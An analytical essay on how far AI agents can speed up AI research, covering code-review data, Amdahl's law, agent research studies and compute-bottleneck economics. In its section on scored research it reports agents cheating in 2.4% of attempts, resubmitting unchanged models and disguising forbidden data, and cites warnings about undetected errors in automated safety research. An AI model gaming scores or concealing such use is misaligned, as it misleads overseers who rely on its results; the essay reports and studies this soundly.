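Besides the usual marks in commits and user accounts belonging to agents, the researchers looked for the standard names that some agents give to their working copies of a project. None of these names appeared in the 2024 data. The share of pull requests with traceable AI use was 3% in the last quarter of 2025, 10% in the first quarter of 2026 and 17% in the second. These pull requests tended to be longer than others and contained about 22% of the submitted lines.

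Like other counts of traces, the 17% is a floor for these repositories, but not necessarily for AI organisations in general. The researchers left out organisations with almost no visible AI use because their settings might have been hiding it, but some of them may really have used very little. The 17% is far below the 80% that the laboratories report. Missing traces probably explain part of the gap, and laboratory staff also have better models and stronger encouragement to use them.

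Among 337 regular contributors to these projects, the median number of lines submitted per quarter rose from about 6,300 in early 2024 to 17,700 in mid-2026, which is 2.8 times as many. At Anthropic, the number of lines per engineer grew to eight times as many over roughly the same period.

The increase was 202% for contributors with detectable AI use and 132% for those without. Many in the second group probably used AI that left no trace, which would make the comparison nearly useless for measuring what AI adds. The group also includes only people who were active in every quarter studied, and people who stay with a project for over two years may take on more work anyway.

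Human review became thinner, although someone other than the author consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests without AI traces. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with AI traces, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by their number of contributors.

The number of comments per line fell much more. In early 2024 reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines reviewed. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 46% of that level for pull requests without AI traces and 36% for those with them. If the average change doubles in length and a reviewer makes the same number of comments on it, the rate halves, so reviewers weren't necessarily spending less time, but they were giving each line less attention.

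Review was weakest among the accounts that merged the most pull requests. The researchers identified 42 accounts that merged at least 300 in a single quarter, usually with automated tools. These accounts produced 5% of merged pull requests in early 2024 and 15% in mid-2026. Over the same period, the share of their work that another person reviewed fell from about half to less than 30%. In repositories active throughout, it fell less, to about 40%. The researchers did not check how much of this code AI wrote.

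The laboratories don't publish comparable numbers, but some of their employees describe working less directly with code. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic had reached a stage where agents do the development and people step in only for exceptions. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more.

At Anthropic, another copy of Claude now reviews every proposed code change before it can be merged. The company ran this reviewer on its old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai.

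## How far can faster coding speed up AI research?

Faster coding can speed up AI research only so far, because the rest of the work still takes as long as before. If a novelist spends a fifth of their working time typing, instant dictation would make them only 25% faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic thinks it applies to organisations as well as computers.

### Amdahl's law

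Suppose a research project takes one unit of time without AI, and coding takes up a share f of it. If AI makes coding s times as fast, the coding takes f/s and everything else still takes 1 − f. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

research speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a project takes 100 days and 40 of them are spent coding, f is 0.4. Coding twice as fast cuts the project to 60 + 20 = 80 days, making it 1.25 times as fast. Coding ten times as fast cuts it to 64 days, making it 1.56 times as fast. Even with instant coding, the other work would still take 60 days, so the project would be 1.67 times as fast.

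| Share of time spent coding (f) | Coding 1.5 times as fast | Coding 2 times as fast | Coding 10 times as fast | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.36 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

In this table, a coding uplift of about 1.5, the central estimate for developers working in good conditions, makes research 7% to 36% faster. If coding were instant, research would speed up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of research time spent on coding. Faster coding alone could therefore double the pace of research only if coding takes up at least half of that time.

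Each further gain in coding speed also matters less than the one before. After a tenfold speedup, coding takes up only 4 of the project's 64 days. Another tenfold speedup would save 3.6 days and make the project 6% faster. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its own researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

### How much of research is coding?

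The evidence on f is thin. In 2024, Owen asked eight AI researchers and engineers to describe their work. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming, and one expected to need about five rounds of debugging to get a fairly complex training method working. Six stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that these steps themselves take little time.

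Owen did not measure participants' hours, but some of their descriptions implied that agents able to carry out well-defined experiments and fix bugs could do the work that fills half of a researcher's time, which would make f about 0.5. Another participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound for the following five years. Instant coding would produce gains of that size if f were between 0.17 and 0.33. A range of 0.2 to 0.5 therefore seems reasonable, with lower values for senior researchers, who spend more time managing others. The interviews are old, but that matters less here because f describes how people spent their time before AI sped up their coding.

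The speedup from faster coding also depends on whether we measure working time or elapsed time. Suppose a researcher works on a project for ten days, four of them coding, and waits another ten days for training runs. Coding is 40% of her working time but 20% of the project's length, so instant coding would make the project 1.25 times as fast, rather than the 1.67 times we would get by counting only her working time. Most researchers fill the wait with other projects, so the effect on their output probably lies between these two figures.

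On the other hand, agents now do more than write code. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents by type of research work, following Epoch AI's list of tasks. In January 2026, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August that category had grown, but so had technical help and monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning remained a very small share. Output isn't the same as time saved, but it makes sense for f to include all the work that AI speeds up, which is a larger share than coding alone.

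Anthropic goes much further, describing direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work. It argues that research would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good research taste and handled only the rest. If people had to do 5% of the work and AI did everything else instantly, Amdahl's law would allow a twentyfold speed-up. But Anthropic has not published a measurement to support the single-digit figure. Direction-setting may also take more time as experiments speed up. If experiments finish ten times as fast, somebody has to interpret ten times as many results, and Anthropic says its staff already have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue.

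### What researchers do with cheap code

Amdahl's law gives the speedup for a fixed project, but a researcher who can produce code faster might change the project. She could test ten versions of an idea rather than two, or build a tool that shows her where a model goes wrong. Either could partly make up for her limited time to think.

Kwa's formula for a researcher's output allows for this through σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. With σ at 0, the formula turns into Amdahl's law. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 for the stages of software development. With σ at 1, cheap code is a much better substitute, and there is no ceiling. For a researcher who used to spend 40% of her time coding, the formula gives:

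| Coding uplift | σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.25 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.51 |
| Unlimited | 1.67 | 1.98 | No limit |

The disagreement over σ matters little at an uplift of 2 but a lot at 10. It is unclear whether an estimate from ordinary software development applies to AI research.

Faster coding can also help researchers get more out of the same chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) lists possible gains including smaller experiments, better-designed ones, better choices about which to run, and less wasted computing power. If building a small trial version takes little effort, a team can test an idea on a tiny model before starting a large run. It can have an agent look for bugs first, since a bug found three days into training wastes three days of chip time. It can also record more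 measurements in each run to answer several questions with one experiment.

There is some evidence that AI helps researchers fix and run experiments faster. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the problem to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two to three days. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per active experimenter there reached a record in August. However, OpenAI also had much more computing power by then, so AI may not explain the whole increase, and running more experiments doesn't necessarily mean learning more.

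Nobody knows how large these gains could become, but Forethought cites a survey in which five AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each human researcher. This would provide 900 times as much research labour of every kind, not just coding. Their direct guesses ranged from 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5 (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very high answers). When they estimated the sources of speed-up separately, the average rose to 14. They may have overlooked some sources at first, or double-counted overlapping gains in the separate estimates.

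### Fifty-two times faster at one task

Anthropic tests how much each Claude model it releases can speed up research code. It gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the program, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

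A program that took an hour would take 20 minutes after Opus 4's changes and 69 seconds after Mythos Preview's. That is a large improvement on this task, but Anthropic warns against treating it as a real speed-up in training, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's engineers had already made their own program 40 times as fast as a careless first version. An AI that could make the careless version 52 times as fast would then make the company's program only 1.3 times as fast.

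Even a real 52-fold speed-up would affect only one part of the research cycle. If running programs took 40% of the cycle, then by Amdahl's law, making them run 3 times as fast would make research 1.36 times as fast, and making them run 52 times as fast would make it 1.65 times as fast. The test score rose by a factor of 17 between the two models, but research would go only 21% faster with the later model than with the earlier one.

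The task also suits an AI system unusually well because the goal is fixed, the program's speed is easy to measure, and little is lost when an attempt fails. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates "narrow" from "broad" capabilities for a similar reason. AI systems could become much better at optimising benchmarks of AI research without improving at a wider range of valuable work.

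### Can agents do a whole research project?

In ordinary research, nobody supplies a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an agent could do research without one. They gave it the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so it could not look up the answers. The researchers behind each paper, who had already spent months on its question, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

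One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a tabular model's input data has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and separate funds for chips.

The agents handled the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven people who answered a survey by Kirgis and colleagues beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

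But they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other, it ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that the overall approach couldn't work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called generalizing from a few failed attempts a "'proof by example' fallacy".

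The agents could ask another AI system to review their drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and its reasons were often the same ones the human reviewers later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, even though both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, in case the original software had held Claude back. The new agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes, but most of the other failures were the same.

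Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The runs couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the criticisms were specific, and the AI reviewer raised many of them too, so bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections.

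The experiment is better evidence against handing whole projects to agents than against large gains from working with them. A researcher checking on the personas agent after five hours could have told it to return to the hypotheses it had skipped. That might have taken half an hour, and the agent would still have done all the engineering.

### When research has a score

Agents did much better in a study that gave them something to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), and found or adapted tests for each. They had agents look for training methods that make models behave better.

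Five agents worked on a problem in parallel. Each proposed a method, wrote it up, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and shared the result with the others. They continued for up to 48 hours. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count. The best methods reduced all ten problems, and they also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

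For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

This comparison is much less fair than it sounds, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. The scoring rule put the researchers at a further disadvantage. A method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one of the tests for its problem, and only the agents could see which test that was and try again.

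A separate comparison by Chen and colleagues gives more evidence about research taste. They started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, so human guidance added no measurable benefit. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, however, the agents seemed to lack exactly that guidance. Both teams used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference probably comes from the task and not the model.

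A likely explanation is how much time and compute a mistake wastes. When an experiment takes half an hour, an agent can try many mediocre ideas and keep the one that works. If every experiment took a month on thousands of chips, 150 attempts would be impractical, and picking the right one first would matter far more. Research taste is therefore most valuable when experiments take a lot of time and compute, as they do for many decisions about how to train a frontier model. Chen and colleagues have a similar worry about safety, that some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make fixes slow to test.

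They also tried something closer to one AI system building the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions and raised the model's score for good behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. It needed only about 2,400 examples. However, the early version had already received some training in good behaviour, and the score covers just the ten chosen problems. The work also improved the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, and people had chosen the goal and the tests.

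A score also gives agents something to exploit. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these attempts resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, and some tried to disguise the use of forbidden data. None became a reported result. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe a harder problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Some important safety research is too fuzzy to score and difficult for people to check. Even without trying to deceive anyone, automated researchers could make systematic errors in this work that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving a company confident in an unsafe model.

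### How much help does OpenAI's research intern need?

OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern falls between these two experiments, because the intern's tasks are well defined but can take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements.

The agents also needed direction. In the same data, for the six months to July 2026, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure covers only tasks where OpenAI could establish the outcome, and it excludes the time researchers lost on failed tasks.

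Delegating a task to an agent can still save time when someone has to intervene. If a researcher hands over a six-hour task and steps in twice for 20 minutes each time, she spends 40 minutes instead of six hours. But she may save very little if she first has to read everything the agent did to see where it went wrong. OpenAI counts whether people stepped in, not how long they needed, so its figure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

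For the same reason, the amount of work agents do is a poor guide to how much they speed up research. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. This isn't equivalent to adding three researchers per person, because the agents do different work and depend on people to set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### From automated coder to research taste

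The difference between coding and judgement is central to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In the group's scenario *AI 2027*, a "superhuman coder" matches the best people at coding but lags behind them in research taste, while a "superhuman AI researcher" also matches the best human researchers in judgement. The group's later forecasts call a milestone similar to the superhuman coder an "automated coder".

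According to Forethought, the group's analysis has the AI coder speeding up software progress by a factor of 5, far less than the AI researcher's factor of 417. Under Amdahl's law, faster coding alone could produce a fivefold speedup only if coding took up at least 80% of research time. The group's estimate also counts indirect gains from abundant AI labour, such as smaller experiments and less wasted computing power, so it depends on how large those gains turn out to be.

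*AI 2027* predicts when the coder will arrive by extending a trend, measured by METR, in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Epoch AI objects that the tasks behind this trend leave out much of what makes research hard. Training a small, old model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear test of success.

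For the step from coder to researcher, the forecasters start with an estimate of how long people would need without help from AI, then allow for AI speeding up the work. Suppose people would need four years. If the coder makes progress 5 times as fast, the step takes less than ten months, or less still if AI picks up some research taste along the way. If the coder makes progress only 1.67 times as fast, as Amdahl's law gives for instant coding with f at 0.4, the step takes 2.4 years. A reader can therefore accept the forecast for the coder without accepting the one for the researcher. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and a member of his team call the effect of better AI models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their own model.

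Anthropic suggests that research taste may be an ordinary skill that AI systems lack for a while and then learn. Its evidence comes from 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude that knew how the session had ended then judged whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and that of Mythos Preview, which came about five months later, 64% of the time.

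The improvement is real evidence, but the 64% covers only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If good and bad moments were equally common, and the 20% held for Mythos Preview, its suggestions would be better than the researcher's choices about 42% of the time. Choosing the next step in a session is also a smaller decision than choosing a project, and its outcome becomes clear within hours.

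Training a model to choose good projects would require a quick and reliable way to judge research. AI reviewers might provide one. Those used by Kirgis and colleagues correctly rejected the agents' two papers, but both papers were bad, so the result doesn't show that the reviewers can tell good research from bad.

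## Would a shortage of computing power hold the speed-up back?

Even an AI system with excellent research taste would have to test its ideas in experiments, because nobody can reliably work out in advance whether a change to a training method will help. AI can write the code for a thousand such experiments overnight, but the supply of chips limits how many it can run. Critics of the idea of runaway self-improvement therefore make the compute bottleneck argument, which is that AI research will speed up only until it makes full use of the chips it has.

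If the stock of chips stayed fixed, research would speed up and then slow down again, because each new improvement tends to take more experiments as the easy ones run out.

### How AI companies divide their compute

AI companies use their chips for experiments and other exploratory work, for the final training runs that produce released models, and for serving users. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this went to final training runs. The rest paid for testing methods at various sizes, generating artificial training data, and training models OpenAI never released.

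The share spent on final runs was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These are rough estimates, because the companies reported total spending but not the cost of each model. One model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated total for final runs, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Even if the true shares were twice as high, final runs would still take less than half of the money at each of the three companies.

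Serving users takes a large part of the remaining compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used more compute for research and development than for serving users in 2024, but split it roughly evenly in 2025. Anthropic has shifted toward research and development. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on compute, and at least 66% of that went to training, research and its own use of Claude, up from at least 52% a year earlier. These shares come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and rely on the article's estimate of what Anthropic spent on free users.

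If final runs take a tenth of Anthropic's research and development compute, as they did at OpenAI, then experiments, internal use and other preparatory work make up almost 60% of its total compute bill. Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it could supply, so it loses sales by giving most of its chips to researchers. That is good evidence that experiments are valuable, but it doesn't show that more researchers would be useless without more chips.

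AI agents that do research also need chips to run. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. If it keeps growing, agents will compete for chips with the experiments they are supposed to run.

### How easily can labour replace compute?

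Whether a shortage of chips would stop an acceleration depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that predicts output from inputs. The usual choice here is the constant-elasticity production function, which Demirer and colleagues also used for the stages of software development:

Y = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

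Y is the pace of research, K is research compute and L is research labour, each as a multiple of its present level. The weight a measures how much compute matters at present. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between compute and labour. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a).

Suppose the weights are equal (a = 0.5), AI multiplies research labour by 30, and compute stays the same. With σ at 0.5, both exponents are −1, so the pace is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/30), or about 1.9 times the original. Even unlimited labour would only double the original pace, because the second term would fall to zero, leaving 1/0.5. With σ at 1, the pace is multiplied by the square root of 30, or about 5.5. With σ at 2, it is multiplied by 10.5.

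| Elasticity (σ) | 30 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 4.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 10.5 | 266 | No limit |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is below 1, the two are complements, and a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on the pace of research. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and there is no ceiling. A rough estimate of σ isn't much help, because an increase from 0.71 to 0.83 raises the ceiling from about 6 times the starting pace to about 32 times.

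The weights matter almost as much, although people often just set them equal. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, the weight on each input should match its share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put the weight on compute at two thirds. That lowers the ceiling from 2 to 1.5 when σ is 0.5, and from 32 to 7.6 when σ is 0.83.

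Researchers at Epoch AI based their bottleneck argument on a value of σ from American manufacturing because nobody had a good estimate for AI. Economists have estimated the elasticity between labour and capital in that industry at 0.7, and the researchers argued that a similar value in AI research would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

### Evidence from four AI companies

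In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to supply that estimate. They collected 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Each record has the company's headcount, its average pay, the rental price of computing power, and how much compute it used for training and for research.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to staff. A company that can easily do research with chips instead of people will respond by buying far more computing power per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will change very little. This gives an equation to fit:

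ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The slope is the elasticity of substitution, which Whitfill and Wu estimated at 2.58 after allowing for permanent differences between the companies. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more research compute per employee. By this estimate, labour could replace compute well enough for research to keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

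But frontier models also grew much larger in those years, and an experiment that was informative for a small model in 2016 may reveal little about a giant one in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted a version that counts how many frontier-sized experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its main models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra frontier-sized experiments.

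The same history can support both answers. Suppose that over some years the price of compute falls by 90%, wages stay the same, and a company doubles its spending on research compute per employee. It now gets 20 times as much compute per employee. Because the company spent more as the price fell, compute seems to be a good substitute for labour, with an elasticity of about 1.3. But suppose the company's frontier model has also become 100 times as large. A frontier-sized experiment now costs ten times as much as before, and the company can run only a fifth as many per employee. It is spending more on something that has become more expensive, as people do with things they can't easily replace, and the elasticity is about 0.7.

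Whitfill and Wu also re-estimated both versions in several ways:

| What they changed | σ, using compute | σ, using frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (main estimates) | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may already have helped | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| A different way of calculating compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
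| Predicting wages from local pay levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as similar in every case, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, which makes the inputs complements rather than substitutes. The practical difference is small, because with equal weights 0.89 still allows research to go more than 300 times as fast. However, the strong substitution in the main estimate depends on a choice about how to price chips. The 1.49 estimate is also too uncertain to rule out values below 1.

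The weakest part of the data is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. But Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other preparatory work as on final runs that year. The press figure may have counted a lot of experimentation as training. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, because it would only shift the constant in the equation, but there is no particular reason to think that it did.

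The fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the version with frontier-sized experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of such experiments a company can run never changes, so the data can't show how much that number matters. An elasticity of zero is also hard to believe if taken literally. With a constant number of experiments, it would mean that hiring more researchers was pointless, yet OpenAI and Anthropic were doubling or tripling their staff every year.

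If the version with plain compute were correct, adding the size of the main models to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate much, but it changed it completely. The headcounts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Other economic models have mostly assumed an answer or put the question aside. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets the elasticity between scientists and compute at 1 in its main model, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves a full account of compute to future research.

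### Could AI researchers get by with fewer chips?

The most detailed reply to the bottleneck argument is Tom Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). Davidson accepts that a shortage of compute would eventually slow an acceleration driven by software alone, but argues that this would probably happen late.

Part of the reply is that the economic estimates, which in Forethought's account range from about 0.45 to 0.87 once converted to σ, come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two. Automated research could multiply labour by thousands, and nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that range. This is a good reason not to trust the manufacturing figure, but it doesn't suggest that the true value is higher, because bottlenecks could just as well be worse at the extremes.

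Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't use them all on the first day, but in ten years it can reorganise around them. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise AI research within days or weeks. They could write the plans that quickly, but they would still need experiments to find out whether a new way of doing research produces better models, so part of the delay would remain.

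The economic estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times as fast, with no extra chips. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the direction is plausible because better researchers waste fewer experiments. The gain depends on AI systems acquiring that kind of judgement, though, and adding more mediocre agents wouldn't produce it. The gain from choosing experiments better is also limited. If one experiment in ten currently teaches the team something useful, even perfect choices would make the same chips only ten times as productive.

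#### More efficient algorithms

Researchers need compute to run experiments, and better algorithms reduce the amount each experiment needs. If a new training method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. Effective compute would then grow along with AI labour, even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

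More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments with the same compute only if it doesn't put the whole gain into training a more capable model. Suppose a company trains its best model with 100 units of compute and has another 100 for research. It tests ideas on models a tenth of that size, so each test takes 10 units and it can run ten. Then its algorithms become twice as efficient. If it keeps studying models as capable as the old ones, each test takes 5 units and it can run twenty. If it uses the improvement to train a more capable model with the same 100 units, a test at a tenth of the size still takes 10 units, and it can run only ten. Companies in a race usually want the better model, but one that was serious about automating research could delay training it and run more experiments instead.

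Allowing for better algorithms also moves compute-based estimates like Whitfill and Wu's towards 1. If the invented company's algorithms became 100 times as efficient while its chips became ten times cheaper, the price of an experiment at a fixed level of ability would fall to a thousandth, and the company could run 2,000 times as many per employee. The elasticity would then be about 1.1 instead of 1.3.

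AI systems have already saved some compute directly. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind that found ways to cut the training time of a large language model by 1%. The saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it frees enough compute for only about 1% more experiments.

#### Is a low ceiling plausible?

Forethought also argues against a low elasticity. If σ were about 0.7, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could make AI software improve only about six times as fast as today. Forethought considers any limit below a tenfold speed-up implausible, because such researchers could shrink experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the system. A washing machine factory has much less room for such savings. Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

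AI researchers' guesses only partly support a high elasticity. In the survey, five researchers imagined having 900 times as much research labour, and they guessed an average speed-up of fivefold when asked directly. With equal weights, that corresponds to a σ of about 0.72, almost exactly the manufacturing figure that Forethought considers too pessimistic. When they guessed the separate sources of speed-up, the average rose to 14-fold, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.88, within Forethought's range. The case for a high elasticity therefore depends quite heavily on which way of asking produces better guesses.

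With 1,000 times the labour, the formula gives a tenfold speed-up when σ is 0.83 and a 32-fold one when σ is 1. This gap is larger than Forethought suggests. It says the exact value of σ within its range hardly matters early on, because the curves separate only after labour has grown a great deal. But a tenfold speed-up would still compress a decade of software progress into a year if it lasted.

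Some routes to better AI, such as better tools for existing models or better training data, may also need few large experiments. The bottleneck argument requires every one of these routes to run short of compute, because one working route would be enough. This is a fair point, although generating and filtering data with AI takes chips too. Another suggestion is that unlimited AI researchers could in principle do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. This shows that no ceiling is absolute in theory, but it is useless in practice because those researchers would also run on chips, and would need far more of them than the experiment.

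Overall, Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. It defines one as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) in under a year, without more hardware. This definition is very strict, so someone could put the chance at 10% and still expect AI research to go several times as fast.

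### Does progress on small models carry over to large ones?

Small experiments are the most promising way around a shortage of chips. A company that can learn as much from a model a thousandth the size of its largest can run a thousand times as many tests. But in Whitfill and Wu's formula, a fixed advantage of this kind raises the starting level without changing whether research runs into a ceiling. To keep the ceiling from holding research back, AI systems would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments.

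The agents that Chen and colleagues tested found methods for improving behaviour that also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This result is encouraging, but a factor of 4.7 is far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

Hans Gundlach and others estimate that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for frontier models. Over five years, those rates would reduce it about 8-fold for small models and 98-fold for frontier models. Many of the most valuable improvements must therefore have shown much of their benefit only at large sizes. An automated researcher that tested everything on small models would probably discard some of them.

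The usual formula for AI progress ignores this. It treats a model's capability C as the product of algorithmic quality A and training compute T, so that doubling either one has the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with a deliberately extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, both formulas give a capability of 100. If automated researchers then raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 10, the usual formula gives 10,000, but the alternative still gives 100 because the model is too small to benefit from the better algorithms. Under the alternative, doubling T to 20 would then raise capability to 400. If the alternative is right, AI could discover better algorithms that go unused until somebody builds more data centres.

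Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic explanation. Companies spent those years making their models larger, so they looked for algorithms that work well in large models and had little reason to look for others. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

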